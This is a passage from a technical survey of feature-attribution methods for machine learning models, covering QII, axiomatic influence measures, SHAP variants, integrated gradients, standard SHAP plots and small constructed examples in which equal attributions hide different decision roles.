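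One experiment trained four kinds of model on each data set, both with and without gender as an input. The correlation between gender and the prediction hardly changed when gender was left out, so it cannot show whether a model uses gender as an input. For logistic regression on the income data, it fell from 0.218 to 0.215, and for one of the arrest models it rose from 0.247 to 0.260. Among the models that had gender as an input, its average influence was between 0.012 and 0.044 for the income data and between 0.109 and 0.149 for the arrest data. Its influence was zero in all the models trained without it, but this follows from the definition of influence and is not evidence that QII works.

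Datta and colleagues tested QII on a model to which they had added discrimination, so they knew the right answer. They assigned people random ZIP codes and made the income model reject everyone in the protected group who lived in certain ones. As they increased the share of discriminatory ZIP codes, the influence of gender rose almost linearly, while that of marital status fell.

They also looked at the gap in predicted income between men and women. Replacing marital status narrowed the gap by 0.09, more than the 0.07 from replacing sex. In the arrest data, replacing drug history would have widened the gap between racial groups by 0.08. They conclude that an income classifier that did not use features like marital status would be fairer. Their experiment supports this only for a model that is given random values for the feature after training. A new model trained without marital status could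 pick up the same information from other features, as happened when they left out gender.

The paper also includes reports on three people, which use the Shapley version of QII with approval as the quantity of interest. A positive value therefore means that the input pushes the outcome towards 1 (a high income or an arrest), and a negative value means that it pushes the outcome towards 0.

- Mr X is 23, has never married, and reported capital gains of $14,344. The model put him in the low-income class, although only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 belong there. He might suspect his ethnicity or his country of origin, but the features that did most to put him there were his marital status, his relationship status (he is listed as somebody's child) and his education.
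- Mr Y is 27, works in farming and fishing, has only a preschool education, and reported capital gains of $41,310. The model also put him in the low-income class. His occupation had the most influence on this, and his education had little.
- Mr Z has no history of drug use or smoking, but the model still predicted an arrest. The main influences were his race (he is Black), his year of birth and his gender.

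Mr Z's report is the most useful of the three, because it shows that the model was using his race and not just something correlated with it. Mr X's report is less helpful to him. Datta and colleagues hope that explanations will help people reverse decisions, but a large negative value for marital status doesn't show that he would have been in the high-income class if he were married, because it averages over cases in which other features have changed too. Measuring the influence of marital status alone would come closer to showing this, and changing only that feature to "married" would show whether the model would put him in the high-income class.

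Each of these reports took 7 to 10 seconds to compute for three of the model types and about 42 minutes for the fourth, a kernel support vector machine. The paper did not test whether people understood the reports.

### Influence measures derived from axioms

Zick and other co-authors have also started with the properties that an influence measure should have and derived measures from them. These measures need only a set of cases and their outcomes, so they can be used on a model that nobody outside the company can run.

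Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, began with versions of Shapley's symmetry, dummy and additivity axioms. Their symmetry axiom also requires that relabelling a feature's values, such as by swapping "high" and "low", leaves its influence unchanged. They proved that a measure satisfying all three axioms assigns every feature zero influence.

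The proof starts with a data set in which exactly one combination of values has the outcome 1. By symmetry, a feature's influence is the same whichever combination that is. Adding up the data sets for combinations that differ only in this feature gives a total in which the feature makes no difference to the outcome, so the dummy axiom sets its influence there to zero. By additivity, this zero is the sum of the feature's influences in the separate data sets. Those influences are equal, so each must be zero. Any other data set is a weighted sum of data sets like these, so the feature's influence is always zero.

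They replaced additivity with a weaker axiom about combining separate observations. Apart from a constant factor, only one measure then remains:

χᵢ = Σ |v(a₋ᵢ, b) − v(a)|

Here v is the outcome, and the sum runs over every case a and every alternative value b of feature i for which the changed case is also in the data. The sum counts how often changing the feature alone changes the outcome. In the table of eight loan applicants, the count is 4 for each feature. The measure cannot show that debt works against approval, because swapping the labels "debt" and "no debt" would reverse the direction of the effect without changing the count.

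The count also needs pairs of cases that differ in only one feature. Sliwinski and colleagues found no such pairs in the data they studied, so every feature got zero. They derived a different family of measures from six axioms, including a monotonicity axiom designed to capture direction. If a bank has refused an older applicant, finding even older people whom it also refused should strengthen the case that age counted against her, and finding older people whom it accepted should weaken it. The axioms lead to

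φ(x) = Σ (y − x) × α(‖y − x‖) × s(x, y)

where the sum runs over the other cases y. The function s is +1 if y has the same outcome as x and −1 if it doesn't, and α is any non-negative weight that depends on the distance between them. The result points towards cases with the same outcome and away from the others. A positive number means that, among similar cases, a higher value of the feature makes the outcome that x received more likely.

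With equal weights, the measure of Sliwinski and colleagues gives the approved loan applicant +2 for income, −2 for debt and +2 for history. A second approved applicant, with a high income, a clean history and no large debt, also gets −2 for debt, since more debt would make approval less likely for her too. An attribution of her score would instead give debt a positive sign. The measure's sign therefore shows the direction of a feature's effect, which an attribution's sign does not.

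But the measure cannot distinguish an attribute that an algorithm uses from one that is only correlated with the attributes it uses. Sliwinski and colleagues adapted the measure to numerical scores and applied it to 398,684 records from the Chicago police, who had scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting. The scoring algorithm used eight attributes, not including race. Yet in one of the two cases printed in the paper, race had an influence of 38.55, more than any of the eight attributes except age. They explain that race is correlated with attributes that the algorithm did use, and that only someone able to run the algorithm could confirm that race was not an input.

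## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

SHAP gives each feature its Shapley value in a game whose payoffs are assigned to sets of features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines the payoff of a set as the score we would expect for a person if we knew only those features.

### From the average score to the prediction

In symbols, the payoff of a set of features S is

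v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

where f is the model, X is a random case from the background distribution, and x_S stands for the person's own values of the features in S.

The approved loan applicant has a high income, a large debt and a clean history. Before we know any of this, her expected score is the average, 0.55. Learning her income raises it to 0.65, learning her debt lowers it to 0.55, and learning her history raises it to 0.60, her actual score. The three changes are +0.10, −0.10 and +0.05. Because the loan score is a plain sum and the background features are independent, the changes would be the same in any order, so they are also her SHAP values.

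These values add up to 0.6 − 0.55, the difference between her score and the average. This property, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, is the same as completeness. LIME's coefficients for her are twice as large because they do not use the average as the reference.

The average depends on which applicants are in the background. Suppose the lender compares her only with the four applicants it refused. Their average score is 0.425, and her SHAP values become +0.15, −0.05 and +0.075. Her debt now counts less against her because three of those four also have a large debt. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a version that takes the replacement values from a single case with a different outcome, chosen because it takes few changes to reach.

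Lundberg and Lee proved that attributions satisfying local accuracy, missingness and consistency must be Shapley values. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the case get zero attribution. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed that popular importance measures for tree models violate consistency and can give a feature less importance when its real impact has grown. Consistency compares two models on the same case, so it doesn't imply anything about how the score changes when a feature rises and the model stays the same.

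### Two ways to fill in an unknown feature

To calculate an expected score, we have to fill in the features we don't know. The conditional value function draws them from people who share the person's known features, as in the formula above. The interventional value function, also called marginal, draws them from everyone:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

where X_rest stands for the other features of a random case. The two versions agree when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but they usually calculated the interventional one, which they treated as an approximation.

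Suppose the lender also records whether each applicant has a premium bank account, and that all high-income applicants have one and no others do. The model doesn't use this field. Under the conditional version, learning that the applicant has the account still raises her expected score by 0.10, because it reveals her high income. Whichever of the two facts we learn first contributes 0.10 and the other contributes nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each +0.05. Under the interventional version, learning about the account changes nothing, because we still draw her income from all applicants, so income gets +0.10 and the account gets zero.

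*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the simplest form of this example, a model that returns the first of two yes/no features that are always equal. The conditional version divides the credit equally between them, even though the model never uses the second. This is consistent with the dummy axiom, which gives zero to a player who adds nothing to the game, because in the conditional game the unused feature adds information about the used one.

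Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. To find out how an input affects the output, we should therefore set it by hand and let the others vary as they normally do. Typing "high" into the income field does not change what is in the other fields. They concluded that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was right but the definition it approximated was wrong, and warned other researchers against "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

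The conditional version can also give zero to a feature that the model uses. Suppose that in the background everyone with a high income has a large debt and nobody else does. Income adds 0.2 to the score and debt subtracts 0.2, so learning about either doesn't change the expected score, and both get a conditional value of zero. The interventional values are still +0.10 for income and −0.10 for debt, and clearing the applicant's debt in the model would still raise her score by 0.2.

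The main objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on combinations of features that never occur, like the pregnant men in the discussion of QII. The model's output for such a case may be arbitrary because its training data contained nothing similar. Kjersti Aas and her co-authors argued for the conditional version because the interventional one can give wrong explanations when features are highly correlated.

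Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right choice depends on the purpose. They recommend the interventional version for explaining a particular model and the conditional version for learning about the world the data came from. They illustrate the difference with a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index has an interventional value of zero because it is not an input, but its conditional value is nonzero because it is correlated with the inputs.

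They also ran an experiment for each purpose. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, set the features to their averages one at a time in that order, and recorded how fast the predicted risk fell. The risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because the model's log odds of default are a weighted sum of the features. A feature's interventional SHAP value is therefore exactly the amount by which setting it to its average lowers the log odds.

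The other experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Chen and colleagues fitted a Lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones. But when they fitted an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, the interventional values also spread the credit. Training a different model can therefore provide some of the conditional values' advantage.

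Readers often mistake the purpose of an explanation. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) found that about 42.5% of the 181 business papers they reviewed treated SHAP or LIME explanations as evidence about the data.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version that accounts for how the features affect one another. If a higher income leads people to pay off debts, the value for income includes this indirect effect on the score as well as the direct one, and the method can report the two separately. The user has to supply the causal structure, which is rarely known.

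Replacement values can also influence the prediction themselves. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) examines a language model that classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Replacing words conditionally produced variants such as "plot is fun but brief", which the model gave a 3% probability of being negative. With "practice" in place of "plot", the probability was 51%. A comparison meant to isolate the contribution of "plot" therefore depends just as much on the contribution of "practice".

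Researchers still disagree about which version is standard. In February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* called the interventional version dominant, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* said the conditional version had become standard. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use the interventional version by default, and the shapr package offers many ways to estimate the conditional one. A nonzero interventional SHAP value shows that the model uses the feature, but a nonzero conditional value does not.

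### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's general method, KernelSHAP, gets Shapley values from the kind of regression that LIME uses. It chooses φ₀ and the attributions φᵢ to minimise

Σ π(S) × ( v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ )²

where the outer sum runs over sets of features and the inner one over the features in S. The weight of a set, with M features in all, is

π(S) = (M − 1) / ( C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) )

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the surrogate to match the average score and the actual score exactly. This is how the regression guarantees completeness. With ten features, a set of one or nine features gets 70 times the weight of a set of five. LIME's weights instead fall steadily as more of the person's features change.

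Štrumbelj and Kononenko's two-bit model shows the effect of these weights. For the case (1, 1), the surrogate must start at the average output of 3/4 and reach 1, so the two attributions add up to 1/4. The two sets with one bit have equal weights, so the best fit gives each bit 1/8, its Shapley value. The fit is still imperfect, because the surrogate predicts 7/8 instead of the correct 1 when we know only one bit.

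If there are too many sets to evaluate, KernelSHAP samples some of them and solves the regression approximately. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, it needed fewer runs of the model than sampling random orders did. It uses every run to estimate all the features' contributions, whereas the older sampling method estimated each feature's separately.

### TreeSHAP

Tree models allow a faster calculation. A decision tree sends each case down its branches to a leaf that contains a prediction, and TreeSHAP works through the leaves instead of all 2ⁿ sets of features. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. The result is exact, but users can choose between two value functions, one of which depends on how the tree is arranged.

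The interventional version uses a background data set, while the path-dependent version uses only the tree. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) explains that the path-dependent version follows the person's own branch wherever the tree tests a known feature. Where the tree tests an unknown feature, this version averages over both branches, weighting each by the share of training cases that went down it.

Suppose a lender approves only people with a high income and a clean history. Of every ten people in the training data, four have both, four have neither, one has only a high income and one has only a clean history. Two decision trees apply the lender's rule. One tests income first and the other tests history first, but they make the same decision about everyone. The table gives the SHAP values for an approved applicant.

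| Version | Income | History |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree tests income first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests history first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the first tree, the chance of approval is 0.4 if we know nothing. Her income sends her down the high-income branch, where four in five people have a clean history, so knowing it raises the chance to 0.8. Knowing only her history raises the chance to 0.5, because half of the training cases go down the high-income branch. Income therefore adds 0.4 if we learn it first and 0.5 (from 0.5 to 1) if we learn it second, which averages 0.45. In the second tree, the roles of the two features are reversed.

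*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) acknowledges this inconsistency between equivalent trees but reports that the path-dependent version is the most widely used in practice because it is fast. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports that the XGBoost package has the path-dependent version built in, while the SHAP package offers both and limits the interventional one to 100 background cases. A user can therefore get a different feature ranking for the same model by calling a different package.

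### How accurate the estimates are

For models without a convenient structure, recent estimators are much more accurate than the original KernelSHAP. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) fit a simple model to the payoffs of a sample of feature sets, calculate its Shapley values exactly, and use the sampled sets to correct for the difference between the simple model's payoffs and the real ones. In experiments on eight data sets, the error was up to 11 times lower than with sampling random orders and 6.5 times lower than with KernelSHAP. The version that fits trees was less accurate than KernelSHAP when it had few samples.

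Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) compared eleven estimators in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, allowing each about 100 evaluations per feature. Their own estimator, OddSHAP, had the best average rank. This table gives the mean squared error on three of the eight tasks, as a percentage of the error from sampling random orders.

| Estimator | Cancer (30 features) | NHANES (79 features) | Crime (101 features) |
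|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LeverageSHAP, an improved KernelSHAP | 29% | 18% | 28% |
| RegressionMSR, from Witter and colleagues | 270% | 7% | 21% |
| OddSHAP | 4% | 2% | 5% |

RegressionMSR did better than OddSHAP on two other tasks, one with a text model and one with an image model, so no estimator is best for every task.

Many estimators use paired sampling, which means that whenever they evaluate a set of features, they also evaluate the set of all the others. *PolySHAP* (2026) proved that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives the same values as a regression that also includes a term for every pair of features. Fumagalli and colleagues found the general reason. Any payoff function is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when a set is swapped for its complement, and an even part, which stays the same. Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and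 paired sampling separates it from the even part.

With two features, the whole interaction is in the even part, so nobody can recover it from the two-bit model's Shapley values.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is another complete method, mostly for neural networks, which Mukund Sundararajan and co-authors introduced in 2017. It needs a model with slopes and a single baseline input x′. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case x, adds up the slope for each feature along the way, and multiplies by the distance that the feature has moved:

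IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x is the case being explained and x′ is the baseline. For a linear model with the average person as the baseline, they equal the interventional SHAP values. Janzing and colleagues note that the two can differ for other models. If the model is x₁ × x₂² and both features go from 0 to 1, integrated gradients gives them 1/3 and 2/3, while the Shapley value gives them 1/2 each. An attribution's sign reflects the total change along the straight line from x′ to x, so it can differ from the sign of the slope at x.

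### What the sign means

For a linear model, the interventional SHAP value of a feature is its coefficient times the person's distance from the mean:

φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − mean of xᵢ)

Suppose each year in a job adds 2 points to a credit score, and the average is 5 years. Someone with 3 years gets a SHAP value of 2 × (3 − 5) = −4, and someone with 7 years gets +4, although another year in the job would raise either score by 2 points. The negative sign only means that the first person has less of something helpful than average. To find the direction of the effect, a reader needs the person's value and the mean as well as the SHAP value. Dividing −4 by 3 − 5 gives the coefficient of +2.

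Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, explain a prediction that a person earns less than $50,000 a year. The largest contribution is negative and comes from capital gains, of which the person had none. This value compares having no capital gains with what is usual in the data. It doesn't mean that capital gains count against people in this model, and it doesn't show what a gain of any particular size would do.

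The size of a SHAP value depends on both the coefficient and how unusual the person's value for that feature is. Janzing and colleagues discuss a model that adds two features, each of which is 1 or 2. If 90% of people have a 2 on the first feature and 10% have a 2 on the second, someone with a 2 on both gets +0.1 for the first and +0.9 for the second. Yet changing either one to 1 would lower her score by 1. Sundararajan and Amir Najmi regarded such differences as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues see no problem, because the rarer value does more to explain why her score is above average. That is a good defence if the aim is to explain what makes her unusual, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which feature to change.

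In a non-linear model, dividing a feature's SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean no longer gives the slope. For the model that scores people on age alone, the SHAP values in the four age bins are −0.25, −0.05, +0.35 and −0.05. These are LIME's coefficients multiplied by 3/4, so they are no better than LIME's for predicting what happens in a neighboring bin.

When features interact, a feature can have a positive SHAP value even though removing it would raise the score. In one of Lundberg and Lee's examples, a sickness score is 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. Starting from a healthy person and building up to a patient with both, fever adds 5 to the score if it is added first and subtracts 3 if it is added after the cough. SHAP averages the two, so fever gets a value of +1, as does the cough. Yet if the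 patient's fever went away, the score would rise from 2 to 5.

### What the standard plots show

Most people see SHAP values in a plot, and the type of plot determines how much they can learn about a feature's role.

Each bar in the chart shows a feature's average absolute SHAP value over many cases. For the eight loan applicants, the bar for history is 0.05. The bars for income and debt are both 0.10, although one raises the score and the other lowers it.

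A force plot shows one person's values on a line, with positive values pushing the score up from the average and negative ones pushing it down. A waterfall plot stacks the same values as bars, starting at the average and ending at the person's score. Both plots show each value's sign, so the approved applicant can see that her debt lowered her score.

The plot also doesn't show what would have happened if her history had been poor. Her score would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.50, and the lender would have refused her. Subtracting the +0.05 for history only lowers her score to 0.55, which is just enough for approval. This is because removing a bar takes a feature back to its average contribution, which here is halfway between a clean history and a poor one. She could therefore wrongly conclude from the plot that she would have been approved with a poor history.

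The beeswarm plot comes closest to showing the direction of effect. It has a row for each feature, and each row has a dot for each person, positioned by the SHAP value and coloured by the feature's value. In the row for debt, the applicants with large debts are all at −0.10 and the others are all at +0.10, so more debt goes with a lower score. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) recommends combining many individual explanations in this way to show how a model behaves as a whole.

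Colours are less informative when the effect doesn't consistently rise or fall with the feature's value. In the age model, people in the second and fourth bins are both plotted at −0.05, so younger and older people are mixed together. The plot also depends on the value function. With conditional values, the row for the premium bank account would show high values on the right and low ones on the left, like the row for income, even though changing the account field wouldn't change the prediction.

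| Plot | Importance | Sign | Direction of effect | Pivotal | Which features act together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart of mean absolute values | Yes, on average | No | No | No | No |
| Force or waterfall plot | Yes, for one person | Yes | No | No | No |
| Beeswarm plot | Roughly, from the spread | Yes | Often, if the effect is steady | No | A hint at most |

In a beeswarm plot, people with the same value of a feature can have different SHAP values for it. If the SHAP values are interventional, these differences mean that the feature interacts with at least one other feature, but the plot doesn't identify which.

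SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced for tree models, give a number to each pair of features. A related measure, the Shapley interaction index, averages the difference between a pair's joint contribution and the sum of their separate contributions. For the approved loan applicant, income and history each add 1/4 to the chance of approval if we know nothing else, and together they add 1/2, so they don't interact. Once we know about her large debt, each still adds 1/4 alone, but together they add 3/4, because someone with a large debt needs both. The interaction is 0 when we don't know about the debt and 1/4 when we do, and the index averages these to 1/8.

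Interactions are harder to estimate than single values. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, fit trees to sampled sets of features and calculate the interactions in those trees exactly. Their method had lower errors than two earlier ones across 54 data sets. A correction that improves estimates for single features can worsen estimates for groups of three or more, so they recommend it mainly for models with fewer than 30 features. Even if the estimates were perfect, a person would still have 190 pairs to look through for a model with 20 features.

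## Small constructed cases in which equal importance hides different roles

When a model has only two or three features, someone can list every output and compare the list with the attributions. These small cases show exactly which information the attributions leave out and what would restore it, but not how often trained models mislead people.

### Equal sizes and opposite signs

In the SHAP bar chart for the eight loan applicants, income and debt both have a value of 0.10, although they move the score in opposite directions. Signed values show this difference for the approved applicant with a large debt, with +0.10 for income and −0.10 for debt.

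The signs of the attributions don't show which feature helps and which harms when an applicant has a high income and no large debt, because both features get +0.10. A reader who also sees her feature values can work this out, as long as each feature pushes the score in the same direction over its whole range.

### An important feature with no overall direction

Some features push the score up at both ends of their range. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, use one to prove that a feature can rank high on SHAP importance and have no overall direction. Their model is

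f = a × (X₁² − average of X₁²) + c × X₂

where X₁ and X₂ are independent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and X₁ has a symmetric distribution around 0. The output is U-shaped in X₁. Because the model is a sum and the features are independent, the SHAP values are simply the two terms.

Suppose that X₁ is −2 for one person in eight, 2 for another one in eight, and 0 for everyone else, that X₂ is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and that a and c are both 1.

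| X₁ | SHAP value of X₁ | Effect of raising X₁ by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | +3 | −4 |
| 0 | −1 | +4 |
| 2 | +3 | no higher value |

The average absolute SHAP value is 1.5 for X₁ and 1 for X₂, so X₁ ranks first. But a straight line fitted to the outputs has zero slope in X₁, because the high outputs at one end balance those at the other. As in the age model, two people with the same SHAP value of +3 for X₁ would need opposite changes in X₁ to lower their outputs.

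Kim and colleagues suggest reporting a direction next to each feature's importance. To build their φ-table, they select the features with the highest average absolute SHAP values, rescale all variables to a variance of 1, and fit a linear regression to the model's outputs. The table lists each coefficient with a confidence interval, along with the share of the variation in the outputs that the regression reproduces and a measure of how much the coefficients change when the data are resampled.

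In the example, the coefficient is 0 for X₁ and 0.5 for X₂, and the regression explains only 25% of the variation. A reader who sees a high importance, a zero coefficient and a poor fit can tell that the feature's effect has no single direction, but not that it is U-shaped. A feature whose effect reverses when another feature changes could produce the same values. The reader needs to plot the output against X₁ to tell the two apart.

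### A large effect on the score and none on the decision

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, constructed three examples. Each has three features that can be 0 or 1, and all three are 1 in the case being explained. The attribution method replaces an absent feature with 0, and the decision is positive if the score is at least 1.

In their opening example, the score is

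A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

which is 22 when all three features are 1. The table shows how much each feature adds to the score in every order in which the features can join.

| Joining order | A₁ adds | A₂ adds | A₃ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A₁, A₃, A₂ | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| A₂, A₁, A₃ | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A₂, A₃, A₁ | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| A₃, A₁, A₂ | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| A₃, A₂, A₁ | 11 | 11 | 0 |
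| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 6 | 10 |

A₃ ranks first, but it can never affect the decision, which is equivalent to "A₁ or A₂". If A₁ and A₂ are both 0, the score is 0 whatever A₃ is. If either of them is 1, the score reaches the threshold without A₃, which can only raise it further.

Calculating Shapley values for the decision instead of the score fixes this. A₁ and A₂ then get 0.5 each and A₃ gets 0, which is correct.

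### "Or" and "and"

Under the rule "A₁ or A₂", whichever of the two features joins first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0. In the next example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, the score is A₁ × A₂, so the rule is "A₁ and A₂", and whichever joins second contributes 1. Each of these features joins before the other in half of the orders, so under both rules the Shapley values are 0.5 for A₁, 0.5 for A₂ and 0 for the third feature.

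The rules treat changes very differently. Under "or", both features have to change before the decision does. Under "and", changing either one is enough.

Both rules occur in the loan model. Suppose two approved applicants each have a high income and a clean history, but only one has a large debt. The attribution method replaces their income and history with a low income and a poor history, and leaves their debts unchanged. The applicant with the large debt needs both advantages to get the loan, while the other needs only one. Both applicants get 0.5 for income, 0.5 for history and 0 for debt, but if their incomes fell, only the one with the large debt would lose the loan. Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same switch between rules in a model trained on real loans when they made the lender slightly stricter.

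The exact tie depends on replacing absent features with 0. If fair coin flips replace them instead, each feature gets 1/8 under "or", as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's two-bit example, and 3/8 under "and". The values are larger under "and" because a positive decision is further above that rule's average output. A reader who knew both the average output and the background could tell the rules apart from these values, but the features' ranking is the same under both rules.

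As LIME's kernel narrows, its coefficients fall from 0.5 to 0 under "or", as they did for the two-bit model, and rise from 0.5 to 1 under "and". A narrow kernel therefore gives the two rules different coefficients.

Another way to separate the rules is to report the interaction, which is the joint effect of A₁ and A₂ minus their separate effects. Under "or", each feature has an effect of 1 alone, and the two together also have an effect of 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Under "and", neither has an effect alone, but together they have an effect of 1, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. Here, a negative interaction means that either feature is enough, and a positive one means that both are required. The Shapley value adds half of the interaction to each feature's separate effect, so each feature gets 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 under "or" and 0 + 1/2 = 0.5 under "and".

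Fernández-Loría and colleagues prefer counterfactual explanations, which they define as sets of features that meet two conditions. Setting all the features in the set to their replacement values changes the decision, and doing this for only some of them does not. If C is the decision rule, c is the actual decision and I′(E) is the case after replacing the features in the set E, the conditions are

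C(I′(E)) ≠ c

C(I′(E′)) = c for every smaller set E′ contained in E

Under "or", the only counterfactual explanation is {A₁, A₂}, since both features must change to alter the decision. Under "and", there are two, {A₁} and {A₂}, since changing either feature is enough.

Checking every set takes too long when there are many features, so Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a search that may miss some explanations. It repeatedly extends whichever set of replacements has lowered the score the most. When a set changes the decision, the search removes any unnecessary features and records the rest. It stops after 30 rounds by default. The user can also give each feature a penalty, so that the explanation of a heart-attack warning, for example, lists habits a patient could change and leaves out his sex.

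### A pivotal feature with a value of zero

The third example has the score

A₁ + A₂ − 2A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3A₁A₂A₃

The decision is positive if A₁ is the only feature present, if A₂ is the only feature present, or if all three features are present. It is negative in every other combination.

| Joining order | A₁ adds | A₂ adds | A₃ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| A₁, A₃, A₂ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
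| A₂, A₁, A₃ | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| A₂, A₃, A₁ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A₃, A₁, A₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A₃, A₂, A₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The Shapley values are again 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but here A₃ is pivotal. Changing it to 0 leaves only A₁ and A₂ present, and the decision becomes negative. When a feature joins last, all the others already have their actual values, so its contribution is the effect of changing it alone. For A₃ that contribution is 1, but the average also includes the orders in which it joins second, where its contribution is −1.

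The table compares the three decision rules. The interaction between two features can depend on whether the third is present, so the interaction figures are Shapley interaction indices.

| Decision rule | Shapley values | Interaction of A₁ and A₂ | Interaction of A₃ with each of the others | Counterfactual explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ or A₂ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | −1 | 0 | {A₁, A₂} |
| A₁ and A₂ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | +1 | 0 | {A₁}, {A₂} |
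| A₁ only, A₂ only, or all three | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | {A₁}, {A₂}, {A₃} |

A₃ has a Shapley value of zero, but its interactions of +0.5 show that it plays a part in the decision. The counterfactual explanations show that changing A₃ alone would alter the decision, which cannot be seen from the interactions alone.

Many lenders would reject a model that allowed this kind of cancelling, because a clean history could then count against some applicants. If each feature can move the output in only one direction and there is a single replacement value, a Shapley value of zero does mean that changing the feature to that value would leave the output the same.

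Fernández-Loría and colleagues attribute all of these problems to the averaging. They ask why someone who wants a decision explained should care about an average over the orders in which features can be added, when it may not match what the feature does in any particular situation. The average does serve to divide credit, and they accept that these methods were not designed to explain decisions.

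### Necessary and sufficient features

Necessity and sufficiency, two terms from the study of causation, describe the difference between "or" and "and". *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) defines a feature's value as necessary for an output if changing it alone would change the output, and as sufficient if keeping it guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. Under "or", A₁ and A₂ are each sufficient but not necessary. Under "and", each is necessary but not sufficient, as are all three features in the third example.

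A necessary feature is a pivotal one, except that "pivotal" also requires a stated alternative value. In a weaker sense, a feature is a cause of an output if changing it would make a difference under some other setting of the remaining features. By this standard, A₁ is a cause of the decision even under "or", because changing it would change the decision if A₂ were 0.

Few features in a realistic model are strictly necessary or sufficient, so Mothilal and Tan also define degrees of each. The degree of necessity is the share of cases, among those with this feature value and this output, in which changing the feature would change the output. The degree of sufficiency is the probability of the output when the feature is held at this value and the others vary.

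One of their examples has three yes/no features, all equal to 1, and gives a positive decision if 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. A positive decision therefore requires x₁ and at least one of the other features to be 1. This is the same structure as Shapley's glove market, with x₁ as the only right glove, so with a replacement value of 0 the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The table gives the degrees when all eight combinations of feature values are equally common.

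| Feature | Shapley value | Necessary in this case | Degree of necessity | Degree of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2/3 | Yes | 1 | 3/4 |
| x₂ | 1/6 | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₃ | 1/6 | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The ranking is the same in every column, but only the column on necessity in this case shows that losing x₂ would not change the decision.

Mothilal and Tan argue that counterfactual explanations are about necessity and that LIME and SHAP are mostly about sufficiency. The claim about counterfactuals follows from the definitions, but the claim about LIME and SHAP is only loosely true. A Shapley value by itself measures neither property. For example, if A₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, A₁ has a degree of sufficiency of 1 under "or" and 1/2 under "and", yet its Shapley value with a replacement value of 0 is 0.5 under both.

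### The limits of counterfactual explanations

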